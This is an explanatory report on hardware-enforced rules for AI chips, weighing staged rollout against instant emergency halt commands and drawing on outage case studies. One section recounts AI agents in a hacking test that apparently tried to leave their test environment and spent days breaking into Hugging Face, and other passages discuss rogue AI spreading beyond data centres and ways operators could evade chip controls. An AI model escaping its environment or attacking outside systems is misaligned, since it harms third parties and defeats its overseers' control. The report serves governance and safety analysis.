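# Emergency halt orders on AI chips and the delay imposed by staged rollout

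## Updatable rules on AI chips, staged rollout and halt orders

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic behind large AI models. Companies train and run those models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and only a few firms can make the most advanced ones. This concentration has led researchers to propose enforcing rules about AI on the chips themselves. In these proposals, a *governed chip* would check the computations it runs against a set of rules and block any that broke them. It could also receive new rules after its sale, but only if authorized parties had signed them with cryptographic keys.

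An authority might need to send new rules to AI chips in an emergency. It might want to stop a training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a model) because the model had begun to look dangerous. Or a state might have broken a treaty limit on training, and its treaty partners might want the computation stopped until inspectors had visited. However, engineers who manage large numbers of computers rarely change them all at once. They try a change on a few machines, wait, and then release it to more in steps, because a mistake sent to every machine could damage them all. An authority may not have time for this in an emergency, but skipping it could accidentally disable a large part of the world's AI computing.

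### The flexHEG design

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed public design for a governed chip, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, developed for the British research funder ARIA. The design puts the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a small auxiliary computer, the *guarantee processor*. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read it, encrypt it and, in some configurations, block it.

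If someone tries to break into a flexHEG device's enclosure, a detection circuit wipes the secret keys and can also blow fuses on the AI chip so that it never runs again. The designers keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Any halt has to go through the guarantee processor, which can block the chip without damaging it.

In the simplest design, the guarantee processor only signs statements about past work, for example that a model took fewer than a stated number of operations to train, and the owner can still run anything. In a design that also enforces rules, the processor's firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) holds a *ruleset*, the rules that the chip currently enforces. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of chips that allow a workload up to 10^26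 operations and then halt.

Counting those operations is difficult because a large job runs on many chips that pass results back and forth. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip kept a single running total, the first would add the 3,000 operations behind that result to its own 2,000 and show 5,000, counting its own work twice. Each guarantee processor would therefore keep a separate count for every chip that could have influenced its data, and attach the full list of counts to any data it sends. For a million chips, the list would be roughly 30 megabytes. Because guarantee processors enforce such a rule jointly, a change to the rule has to work between chips as well as on each one.

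A ruleset's *approvers* are the parties whose signatures can change it. They might be the chip's owner alone or a group of states. Petrie and Aarne propose a "k of n" test, in which the guarantee processor holds the public keys of n approvers and accepts a change once at least k of them have validly signed it. With seven approvers and k set to five, any five can change the rules, and any three can block a change by refusing to sign (in general, blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals).

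Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from a stricter configuration in which every approver, probably a major state or bloc, has to sign each rule change. They worry that under anything looser, a majority could write rules to throttle the chips that one rival mainly uses. They accept that unanimity slows agreement and lets the approver most tolerant of risk decide how much risk the whole system tolerates. These drawbacks could be severe in an emergency, because if a halt took the form of an ordinary rule change, the state running the dangerous training could veto it.

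### One update, from draft to enforcement

Suppose the approvers want to lower the cap from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Engineers draft the change, and each approver's experts examine it before the approver signs a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the change only alters a number within a range fixed beforehand, the chips might require fewer signatures than for a firmware rewrite, a distinction Petrie and Aarne suggest.

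The companies that operate the chips can receive the file by any channel, including a storage device carried into a data centre with no internet connection, because the signatures prove where the file came from. The guarantee processor computes the file's fingerprint itself and checks the signatures one by one, skipping unknown signers and duplicates. It accepts the file when the count reaches k. With rollback protection, a safeguard on some existing devices, it also compares the file's version number with a value in secure memory and rejects the file if it is too old. The chip then loads the new rules, and a job that reaches 10^25 operations stops.

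Nothing so far requires an operator to install the file. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary installation is good enough where the guarantee processor only produces statements, because each statement also identifies the rules it refers to. It doesn't work for enforcement, because an operator who wants to train past 10^25 operations can keep the old version. They propose to make old versions expire by requiring the chip to have a periodic *licence*, a signed permission to run for a limited time or number of operations. Each licence would specify the lowest version it is valid for. The length of the licence sets the delay, so with three-month licences an operator could ignore an update for up to three months.

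Aarne and Petrie also consider a softer arrangement, in which owners prove which version their chips run and face retaliation if they fall behind. A state could cheat by proving that it had installed the new rules and then secretly returning to the old version, if its chips allow that. If they don't, it could wait to install the new rules until every other state had done so, and would then be the only one still able to break them.

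### Staged rollout

A *staged rollout* releases a change to a small share of devices first and widens the release only if checks find no problems. The schedule below illustrates this for a fleet of one million governed chips, and its intervals are not recommendations.

| Start | Share on the new ruleset | Chips | What engineers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | 1% | 10,000 | Chips restart, report the new version and finish known test jobs at the usual speed |
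| Hour 12 | 10% | 100,000 | The same across other chip models, sites and kinds of work; complaints about blocked jobs |
| Hour 24 | 50% | 500,000 | Very large jobs; operation counts that pass between chips on old and new versions; load on the servers that supply updates and licences |
| Hour 48 | 100% | 1,000,000 | Chips that were offline or rejected the update |

The wait at each stage is the *soak time*, and the share of devices that a faulty change can harm is its *blast radius*. A fault that engineers notice during the first soak has reached 10,000 of the million chips. An *unstaged push* sends the change to every chip at once, which puts them all at risk before anyone has seen it run outside a laboratory.

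The percentage of AI chips updated can understate how much work a faulty change would disrupt. The chips in a large training run work in step, and when one stops the others usually wait for it. If engineers chose the first 1% at random, a job on 10,000 chips would almost certainly include at least one updated chip (the chance of including none is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^−44), so a faulty change could stall almost every large job in the fleet at the first stage. The first 1% should therefore consist of whole clusters, even though a handful of clusters will not include every chip model or kind of work.

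A new rule can block work it should allow or allow work it should block. Petrie and Aarne expect both kinds of error from rules that infer the kind of work from patterns such as power use and memory traffic. Owners of wrongly blocked jobs will complain quickly, but nobody will complain about wrongly allowed jobs, so engineers would have to run forbidden test jobs at each stage to find those errors. Some faults will still get through, such as a bug in a three-month timer that a two-day trial will not expose.

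When a check fails, engineers normally *roll back*, or return the affected devices to the previous version. On governed chips, rollback protection blocks this. Engineers would have to repackage the old rules under a higher version number and collect k signatures again while the faulty version stayed in place. Approvers could sign the return package in advance, but then anyone who obtained it could use it to escape the new rules. Alternatively, the chips could leave the stored version number unchanged until the last stage, but this would again allow the quiet return to old rules that Aarne and Petrie describe.

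Rival states may also quarrel over the order in which their chips update. On the schedule above, half the fleet stays under the old rules for two days after the first chips switch to the new ones, and each state has a reason to want its own chips in that half.

### Order, command and stop

People use the word "halt" for a decision, a message and an event in hardware. The *halt order* is an authority's decision that certain AI computation must stop. It is a legal or political act and by itself changes nothing on any chip. The *stop command* is the signed message that makes chips carry out the order. It could be a new ruleset that permits nothing, or a short instruction that the existing firmware already recognises. A chip stops when its guarantee processor has received the command, verified it and blocked further work.

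A halt order, a valid command and an actual stop do not always occur together. An authority may issue an order but fail to get the signatures for a command. A thief with enough stolen keys could send a valid command without an order. A valid command may never reach a data centre that its owner keeps disconnected from all outside networks. Chips may also stop without an order. Aarne and Petrie warn that if approvers cannot agree on the next update before the current one expires, all devices would lock down or fall back to a *baseline ruleset* that still allows small-scale work. A claim that a halt "takes an hour" therefore means little unless it specifies which events start and end the hour.

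Staged rollout depends on time passing between stages, but a halt order is useful only if computation stops soon. If a stop command went out on the 48-hour schedule, and every chip stopped the moment its stage began, the average chip would still run for 34.7 hours and half the fleet would keep working at full speed for two days. The training run that prompted the order might well be in that half. Sending the command to all chips at once removes the delay, but also the chance to find out on a small scale whether the command stops the wrong chips or leaves chips unable to restart. Staging also gives a weaker warning for halts than for other changes, because the clearest sign of trouble, a chip that stops working, is the intended result of a halt.

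### What exists in late 2026

There is no public evidence that anyone operates a fleet of governed chips. FlexHEG consists of design papers from April 2025 and a prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention the prototype, which measures power use at high resolution. It is unclear whether anyone is building the full device.

Several of the parts already exist. Many processors run only firmware that their manufacturer has signed. In 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold security processors in tamper-responsive enclosures with the top rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat that has to escape. Petrie and Aarne also think that state attackers could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

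By one estimate, built-in hardware would take one to four years to reach all leading chip designs, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI work. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would then finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Firmware that made existing chips depend on periodic authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator could arrive sooner. It would be weaker, though, because an attacker with physical access can sometimes get unsigned firmware past the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right instant.

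US lawmakers and Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, are moving towards location tracking. In early December 2026 the journalist Eastland reported, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Exporters could comply without using any mechanism on the chip itself, because the version a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, accepts periodic on-site audits.

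The US chip industry's trade association opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could implement the measures, though he had nothing in writing. Within weeks, Nvidia announced that customers outside the United States who rent out AI computing would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland describes the software as a tool that can track where processors are for US government audits, and doesn't mention any ability to stop the processors.

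## How quickly a halt has to take effect

Sending a stop command to every chip at once, instead of over 48 hours, would stop the last half of the fleet two days sooner. Whether those two days matter depends on how long after the first sign of danger the command is sent, and on how much harm the chips can do before they stop.

### From the first sign of danger to a stopped chip

The total delay has five parts. Detection lasts from the start of the dangerous activity until an authority learns of it, and decision lasts from then until the halt order. Signing ends when enough approvers have signed the stop command, delivery when the command reaches the chip, and enforcement when the chip stops.

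Staged rollout directly lengthens only the delivery of a halt order. It might even shorten the decision to issue one, because officials may hesitate less if they can watch the halt take effect on 1% of chips first instead of having to stop them all at once.

Signing can take longer than a staged rollout. Suppose seven approvers would need 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20 and 60 hours to sign. The command is valid after 8 hours if any five signatures are enough, but only after 60 hours if all seven are required. The 52-hour difference is longer than the 48-hour rollout.

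A treaty's procedures could take longer still. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their draft gives a state accused of cheating 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation fails, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can decide by consensus to order an inspection. The accused state then has 24 hours to open the site.

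A complaint that went through all these steps would take up to six days, plus the council's deliberations, for which the draft sets no deadline. If a halt followed immediately, staged rollout would increase the total from six days to eight. Scher and colleagues borrowed the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation. They cut this to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they concede that this may still be too long.

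Their draft also allows faster decisions. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the training limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would last thirty days unless the council extended it. The technical body could also pause a training run it was already monitoring if the model showed worrying abilities. For runs that developers have declared, the decision might therefore take only hours, and a two-day rollout would be the longest part of the delay.

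### What a cluster computes while it waits

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second. This is about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, because chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting for data. In a day, the cluster performs

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

A run of 10^26 operations would take this cluster 29 days, so each day of delay allows another 3.5% of the run to be completed. An authority that noticed the run at its halfway point could stage the halt over 48 hours and still stop the run when it was about 57% complete.

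Scher and colleagues propose much lower limits. Article IV of their draft treaty bans training runs using more than 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model using more than 10^23. The cluster would pass 10^24 in just under seven hours and 10^23 in 42 minutes. In 48 hours, it could perform almost seven times as many operations as the treaty allows for an entire run.

Passing the limit would break the treaty but would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. The limit was deliberately set below the level of leading 2025 models. The paper puts DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from that period, at about 3 × 10^24 operations, which the cluster would match in 21 hours. The gap leaves room for better training methods, but by an estimate the paper cites, such methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations in 2027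 would be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^24 in 2025, so the same seven hours would produce a much more capable model.

Smaller clusters take longer to reach either figure and are harder to find. The last column below shows how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find a data centre of each size.

| Chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
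| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy; its size and power use give it away |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months | Probably within reach of intelligence services |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years | Possibly quite difficult below this size |

The clusters that pass a limit fastest are therefore the easiest to find. A cluster of 1,000 chips might stay hidden, but it would need a month to reach even the lower limit, so taking two days to roll out a halt would make little difference.

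A halt that takes effect an hour before a training run ends leaves the model unfinished, though it may still be useful if the developer has saved a recent copy. Once the run is over, the developer has a finished model that can run on far fewer chips than it took to train. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous models before training finishes, because afterwards governments would have to control their use as well.

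### Which emergencies leave time

A training run that is approaching a limit gives the most warning. Under the MIRI draft, developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before starting them, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the runs in writing. From the number of chips, the inspectors could work out roughly when a run would reach the limit. Governed chips that count operations would also stop at the limit without a halt order. An authority would need an order only if it lowered the limit during the run or if the model began to look dangerous before the run reached the limit. If the 100,000-chip cluster were 40% of the way through a run of 10^26 operations, the run would have 17 days left.

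A treaty breach may go on for a while before anyone detects it. If the same cluster trained in secret for ten days, it would perform 3.5 × 10^25 operations, and a two-day rollout would add a fifth to that. How much the delay matters depends on how soon the cheating state could gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues think that AI systems able to automate AI research could produce superintelligence within "months or a couple years". On that estimate, a delay of a few days is tolerable near the start of the process but could be disastrous near the end, and outsiders may not know which stage a secret project has reached. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how long an actor would need to reach a given level of ability as an open research question.

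A state that plans to cheat would also have good reason to use chips without guarantee processors, or chips it had tampered with. A stop command wouldn't work on those chips however fast it travelled, so the other states would have to rely on sanctions or sabotage.

Theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, leaves much less time. A halt helps if it reaches the thief's chips before the thief copies the weights elsewhere, which might take hours or less. After that, the authority would have to stop every copy. Aarne and Petrie expect malicious actors could still get small numbers of unregistered chips under their scheme. They doubt this would prevent the scheme from governing the most powerful models, because training one takes more chips than that. This is less reassuring after a theft, because the thief only needs to run the model.

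Delay is most dangerous when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human oversight, are attacking outside computer systems. Each action can do new damage or give the agents access to another machine, so an authority may have only minutes or hours to limit the harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, reconstructed the timing from unnamed sources and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. An agent first tried to leave OpenAI's test environment around 9 July, and the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July.

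Hugging Face stopped the intrusion at its own end by closing the security hole, rebuilding the affected machines and revoking the stolen credentials. It still didn't know which model had powered the agents when it disclosed the attack on 16 July (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI's staff found clues in their own logs on 18 and 19 July. By about 20 July, when the two companies first spoke, OpenAI had attributed the attack to its own agents, and it announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

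On this timeline, OpenAI, the company that could have switched the agents off, took about nine days from the start of the attack to detect it. Even if OpenAI had sent a stop command as soon as the attack was attributed, and every chip in the world had stopped within a second, the halt would have come a week after the intrusion ended.

OpenAI disputes parts of the Reuters account but did not tell Reuters which parts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* relays OpenAI's version, in which OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems, and the two teams then made contact. The accounts conflict only if OpenAI's team discovered the activity before Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. An outside review is unlikely to settle whether it did, because OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and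 Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

There were earlier warnings. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the attack to more than two months before it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. OpenAI also claims, in hindsight, that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, using them in the internal tests could have saved most of the nine days, several times what an unstaged push saves compared with a 48-hour rollout.

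A faster stop command would have mattered if someone had noticed the attack as it began. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, or about 240 an hour if spread over three full days. A halt within the first hour would have prevented almost all of them. On the 48-hour schedule, an order given on the morning of 11 July would not have reached the last half of the fleet until 13 July, the day the intrusion ended.

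However, OpenAI was running the test itself and could have ended it without a signed command from any government. An outside authority's stop command is useful when the operator refuses to act or has lost control of its own chips, but here OpenAI hadn't realised that there was anything to stop.

An authority might also have ordered a general halt on 16 July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. This could have slowed the investigation. Hugging Face was using AI to analyse the attacker's actions, and it says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran an openly available model on its own hardware, and a halt that covered this hardware would have stopped the analysis. A halt also would not have revoked the stolen credentials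 or removed any programs the agents had left running on ordinary processors.

### Finding the hardware

To halt only the dangerous computation, someone has to know where it is running. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list locating it first among their measures for an emergency shutdown. They suggest, for example, tracing a rogue AI system, one operating outside human control, through its internet address. This could work if the system has spread to only a few data centres, but they think it could be effectively impossible if many copies are running on home computers.

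Their list also includes measures that would limit the harm and allow more time for the search without stopping any chips. Cloud providers, banks and freelance work sites could check that their customers are human, which would make it harder for a rogue system to rent more chips or earn money. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could have their own circuit breakers to prevent one failure from setting off others.

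Barnett and colleagues consider shutting down an AI system fairly straightforward if it is confined to data centres. They rate data-centre controls, including kill switches for chips, as technically ready, but give mechanisms built into the chips, such as flexHEG, their lowest rating. An authority that knows the site and physically controls it may therefore not need such mechanisms. For a system that has spread to personal computers, they suggest researching last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but they are unsure whether any of these would work.

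Finding the data centres could take longer than a staged rollout. Scher and colleagues estimate that governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks, and their draft gives states 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. If the authorities began searching only after an emergency had started, the search could take up all the time saved by skipping the staged rollout. With an up-to-date register, they could look up a suspect site's owner and address immediately. Aarne and Petrie also call for an international registry of relevant chips and data centres, mainly to detect secret stockpiles.

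Without such a register, an authority might send the stop command to every governed chip, since it wouldn't need to know where they are. This would stop a great deal of harmless work and still miss chips without guarantee processors.

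## Why pushing a change to every device at once causes mass outages

A stop command sent to every governed chip might reach a million devices running nearly the same firmware. If the command triggers a firmware bug on one chip, it will probably trigger the same bug on all of them at about the same time.

Spare capacity does not protect against this. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of disabling each of a million chips, and the chips fail independently, for example because of worn parts. The number of failures will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 10,000, so an operator with 2% of its chips in reserve could keep running. Now suppose instead that the update has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that disables every chip that loads it. The average number of failures is still 10,000, but 99 times out of 100 no chips fail, and the other time all million fail, including the reserve.

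Testing catches many mistakes of this kind. Engineers call the ones that tests never triggered *latent faults*. These can sit in a device for years without doing harm, until a change makes the device do something new.

Pushing an update to every device at once can leave no healthy devices if the update has a latent fault. A staged rollout keeps most of the fleet healthy when such a fault appears, though it doesn't make the fault less likely. Engineers can then compare the healthy devices with the failing ones and see that the update, not an attack, caused the failures. The healthy devices can also take over urgent work and run the tools engineers need for repairs.

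### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a serious error crashes the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files describing new patterns of attack, called Rapid Response Content, without a staged rollout.

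CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of Falcon included a template for spotting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The template had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because Falcon then never looked for the missing value. CrowdStrike's tests and the four files it released for this template in March and April all used a wildcard there.

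At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file with a real pattern in the 21st field. The tool that checks such files passed it, because the tool was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. When Falcon next used the template, it tried to read a 21st value that was past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file had affected 8.5 million Windows devices by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines.

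Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but most of those that had crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to reboot to give the machine a chance to download the corrected file before the next crash, preferably over a wired connection, which gets online faster than Wi-Fi. If this failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, which could require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft released a tool for building USB repair drives and sent hundreds of engineers to help. About 97% of Falcon installations were back online by 24 July and 99% by 29 July.

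CrowdStrike's staff trusted the file partly because earlier releases had gone well, but none of those releases had used the 21st field, so they provided no evidence about it. A short first stage would have provided much better evidence, because the crashes began almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the same machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

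### Cloudflare, July 2019

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors, passing on traffic and filtering out attacks. In 2019 the company released its software in stages over hours or days, trying new code first on its own employees' traffic, then on some non-paying customers, and then at three locations around the world. The firewall rules that identify attacks skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new threats. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) reports that Cloudflare used this faster route that May to protect customers from a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, and that attempts to exploit the flaw soon surged.

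The rule that caused the July outage made a minor, non-urgent change to how Cloudflare detected a familiar kind of attack, but the company's procedure let engineers release any firewall rule to the whole network at once. They were changing about eight rules a day. They released this one in "simulate" mode, in which a rule examines real traffic but blocks nothing.

Even in simulate mode, the servers had to run the rule. It contained a search pattern with two consecutive parts that could each match any text, so when a match failed, the software went back and tried other ways of dividing the text between them. Graham-Cumming shows that a simplified version of the pattern takes 23 steps to match "x=x" but 555 when twenty x's follow the equals sign. The full pattern used up the processing capacity of every server that handled web traffic. Cloudflare's tests had checked whether the rule caught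 the right requests, but not how much processing it needed. A safeguard against excessive processor use would have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake some weeks earlier.

The rule went out at 13:42 UTC, through a system that usually reached every machine in under three seconds. Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. Some staff first suspected a new kind of attack, and the team didn't identify the firewall as the cause until 14:00. They decided to switch the firewall off worldwide, but the login service for their internal tools ran on the network that had just failed. They had to use a bypass that few of them had practised, and some of their credentials had expired. A member of the team switched the firewall off at 14:07, and traffic recovered within two minutes.

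*Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), a post on the system-failures blog Surfing Complexity, concluded that Cloudflare's outage was more widespread because the company had no way to release firewall rules gradually. However, the switch-off command that ended the outage also went to every server at once. Sending it in stages would have kept most of Cloudflare's customers offline for longer.

### Cloudflare, December 2025

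In December 2025, a switch-off like this caused an outage at Cloudflare. A critical vulnerability in React, software that many websites use, had become public that week. Cloudflare's engineers were gradually rolling out an increase in a memory buffer from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte so they could inspect more of each incoming request for attacks (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger buffer. They turned the tool off because nobody needed it at that moment and it had no effect on customers' traffic.

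Cloudflare's engineers did this through a separate configuration system that has no stages and reaches the entire fleet within seconds. They used a killswitch, which quickly disables a rule that causes problems. Cloudflare had used it successfully before, and the engineers followed the written procedure. But this rule was of a type that runs another set of rules, and nobody had ever applied the killswitch to that type. The servers skipped the rule as intended. They then tried to read the results it would have produced, which didn't exist, and returned errors to visitors.

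The error had been in the code for many years. It affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, and they were offline for about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. Automated alerts arrived within three minutes, and the reversal took about a minute to spread once engineers sent it. Customers on a newer version of Cloudflare's software were unaffected, because Cloudflare had rewritten that version in a programming language that prevents this type of mistake.

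This outage most resembles a faulty halt. The engineers were responding to a real emergency and staged the change they thought might be risky, but the servers failed because of another command that only turned something off.

### Why "only data" can still crash a device

CrowdStrike correctly stresses that Rapid Response Content "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver", but data determine which parts of a program run and what they work on. The July file contained no new instructions, but it replaced a wildcard with a real pattern, which made Falcon carry out a comparison that no customer's machine had carried out before. Cloudflare's killswitch command likewise made its servers reach a line of old code that they had never reached in that state.

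The 2019 outage fits this description less well. Cloudflare's pattern-matching software was in constant use, and the company let rules skip the staged rollout because it wanted speed, not because it thought rules were harmless. Simulate mode did give a similar false sense of safety, though, since a rule that blocks nothing can still overload the machine that runs it.

The same error would be easy to make with governed chips. Under Petrie and Aarne's suggestion, cutting the cap from 10^26 operations to 10^25 might need fewer signatures. Suppose a job has already performed 3 × 10^25 operations when the new cap arrives. The guarantee processors would then have to handle a job far over its limit, which could never happen under a fixed cap because they would have stopped the job when it reached the limit. If the code for this case contains a mistake, the one-digit edit could crash every chip working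 on a large job. Fewer signatures may be reasonable if approvers are only agreeing on a policy, but the edit still needs as much testing as new code.

### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and now releases Rapid Response Content to successively larger groups of machines, waiting after each group. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can schedule updates separately for test machines and critical systems, or keep a system on a particular content version. Falcon can now also detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and put it into a safe mode. CrowdStrike doesn't mention an emergency route that skips the stages, so it is unclear whether one still exists.

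After 2019, Cloudflare kept the ability to deploy firewall rules globally in an emergency when an attack was under way, though Graham-Cumming announced that they would otherwise go through stages like other software. The distribution system still delivered other kinds of configuration to the whole network in seconds. On 18 November 2025, a faulty data file for detecting bots went out this way and disrupted Cloudflare's network for more than two hours. The company was still reviewing the system when the killswitch command went through it on 5 December. Two weeks later, in its *Code Orange* plan, Cloudflare acknowledged "a serious gap" between its handling of software and of configuration.

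Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that a new component called Snapstone now packages configuration changes, releases them gradually, monitors the servers and automatically reverses a change if they start to fail. If a server can't read a new file, it should keep using the last one that worked. Engineers also now have backup ways to log in to 18 important services during an outage, and more than 200 staff practised using these backups in April.

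Cloudflare still appears to make some changes instantly. It says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, but it doesn't describe the exceptions. In its December plan, it called near-instant deployment useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Cloudflare has a good reason to keep some form of instant deployment, since engineers ended both the 2019 outage and the one on 5 December by sending a correction everywhere at once.

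### How far the comparison with chips holds

We can't estimate from these outages how often an unstaged push goes wrong, because companies seldom publish detailed accounts of the ones that work. The rate must be very low, since Cloudflare's distribution system carried about 350 changes a second in 2019 and the company had gone six years without a global outage. But heavy use also uncovers faults, and a halt mechanism on governed chips might go unused for years. Unless someone had tested it on real hardware, its first full trial would come during an emergency.

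The harm from a failure depends largely on how long recovery takes, and recovery time differed far more between these cases than the time it took to stop the faulty change. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a fourth outage that helps show why. A cleanup task should have deleted only the blocks of customers' internet addresses marked for removal, but its request left one value blank, and the server returned a list of every block. The task worked through the list one block at a time, so an engineer was able to stop it after it had removed 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Stopping it didn't restore the settings it had already deleted, and engineers had to rebuild some of them.

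| Outage | Time until engineers stopped the faulty change | Time until recovery | What delayed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | Almost 11 days, to about 99% | Crashed machines could not stay online to fetch the correction |
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | 25 minutes | 27 minutes | Very little |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 24 minutes | 25 minutes | Very little |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 50 minutes | About 5 hours | Deleted settings |

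Cloudflare recovered quickly in 2019 and December 2025 because its servers could still receive commands. Whether governed chips could recover as quickly depends on what fails. If a stop command blocks the AI chip but leaves the guarantee processor running normally, a second command can release the chip. If the command crashes the guarantee processor, the chip can't receive a second command, like the Windows machines, because everything that enters the chip has to pass through that processor.

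A governed chip that receives a faulty update could be harder to repair than the computers in the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike's customers repaired their computers by bypassing Falcon and deleting the faulty file. A governed chip has to prevent this, or its owner could delete any rule. Opening a flexHEG device's enclosure would wipe its keys. Even if the chip can still receive the previous ruleset, rollback protection may make the chip reject it. In the worst case, the owner would have to replace the chip.

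Designers could reduce this risk by giving the guarantee processor a small, permanent program that can still check signatures and load new rules after the current rules crash. The program would need to keep the chip under a restrictive baseline ruleset until the new rules load. Otherwise, an operator could escape the rules by crashing the chip on purpose.

In other respects, recovery should be easier for chips. They sit in data centres with wired connections and technicians on site, whereas many of the computers that CrowdStrike disabled were remote workers' laptops. A training run can also resume from a saved copy once its chips work again. A saved copy is less help to a hospital or bank that depends on an AI service running on the same chips. The engineers might need such a service too, as Hugging Face did during its investigation.

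The companies' remedies are harder to transfer to governed chips, because they aim to keep devices working. Snapstone reverses a change when servers begin to fail. A similar system on governed chips would cancel a halt when the first chips stopped working. Tuber and Trumic plan a circuit breaker that blocks changes that spread too quickly or too widely, and a legitimate general halt would do both. Keeping the last file that worked makes sense for a website, but a chip that did this after receiving a damaged stop command would continue the dangerous job, and the operator might have damaged the command deliberately. Customers who can keep their systems on an old version are safer from faulty updates, but an operator who could do the same with a chip's ruleset could ignore every new restriction.

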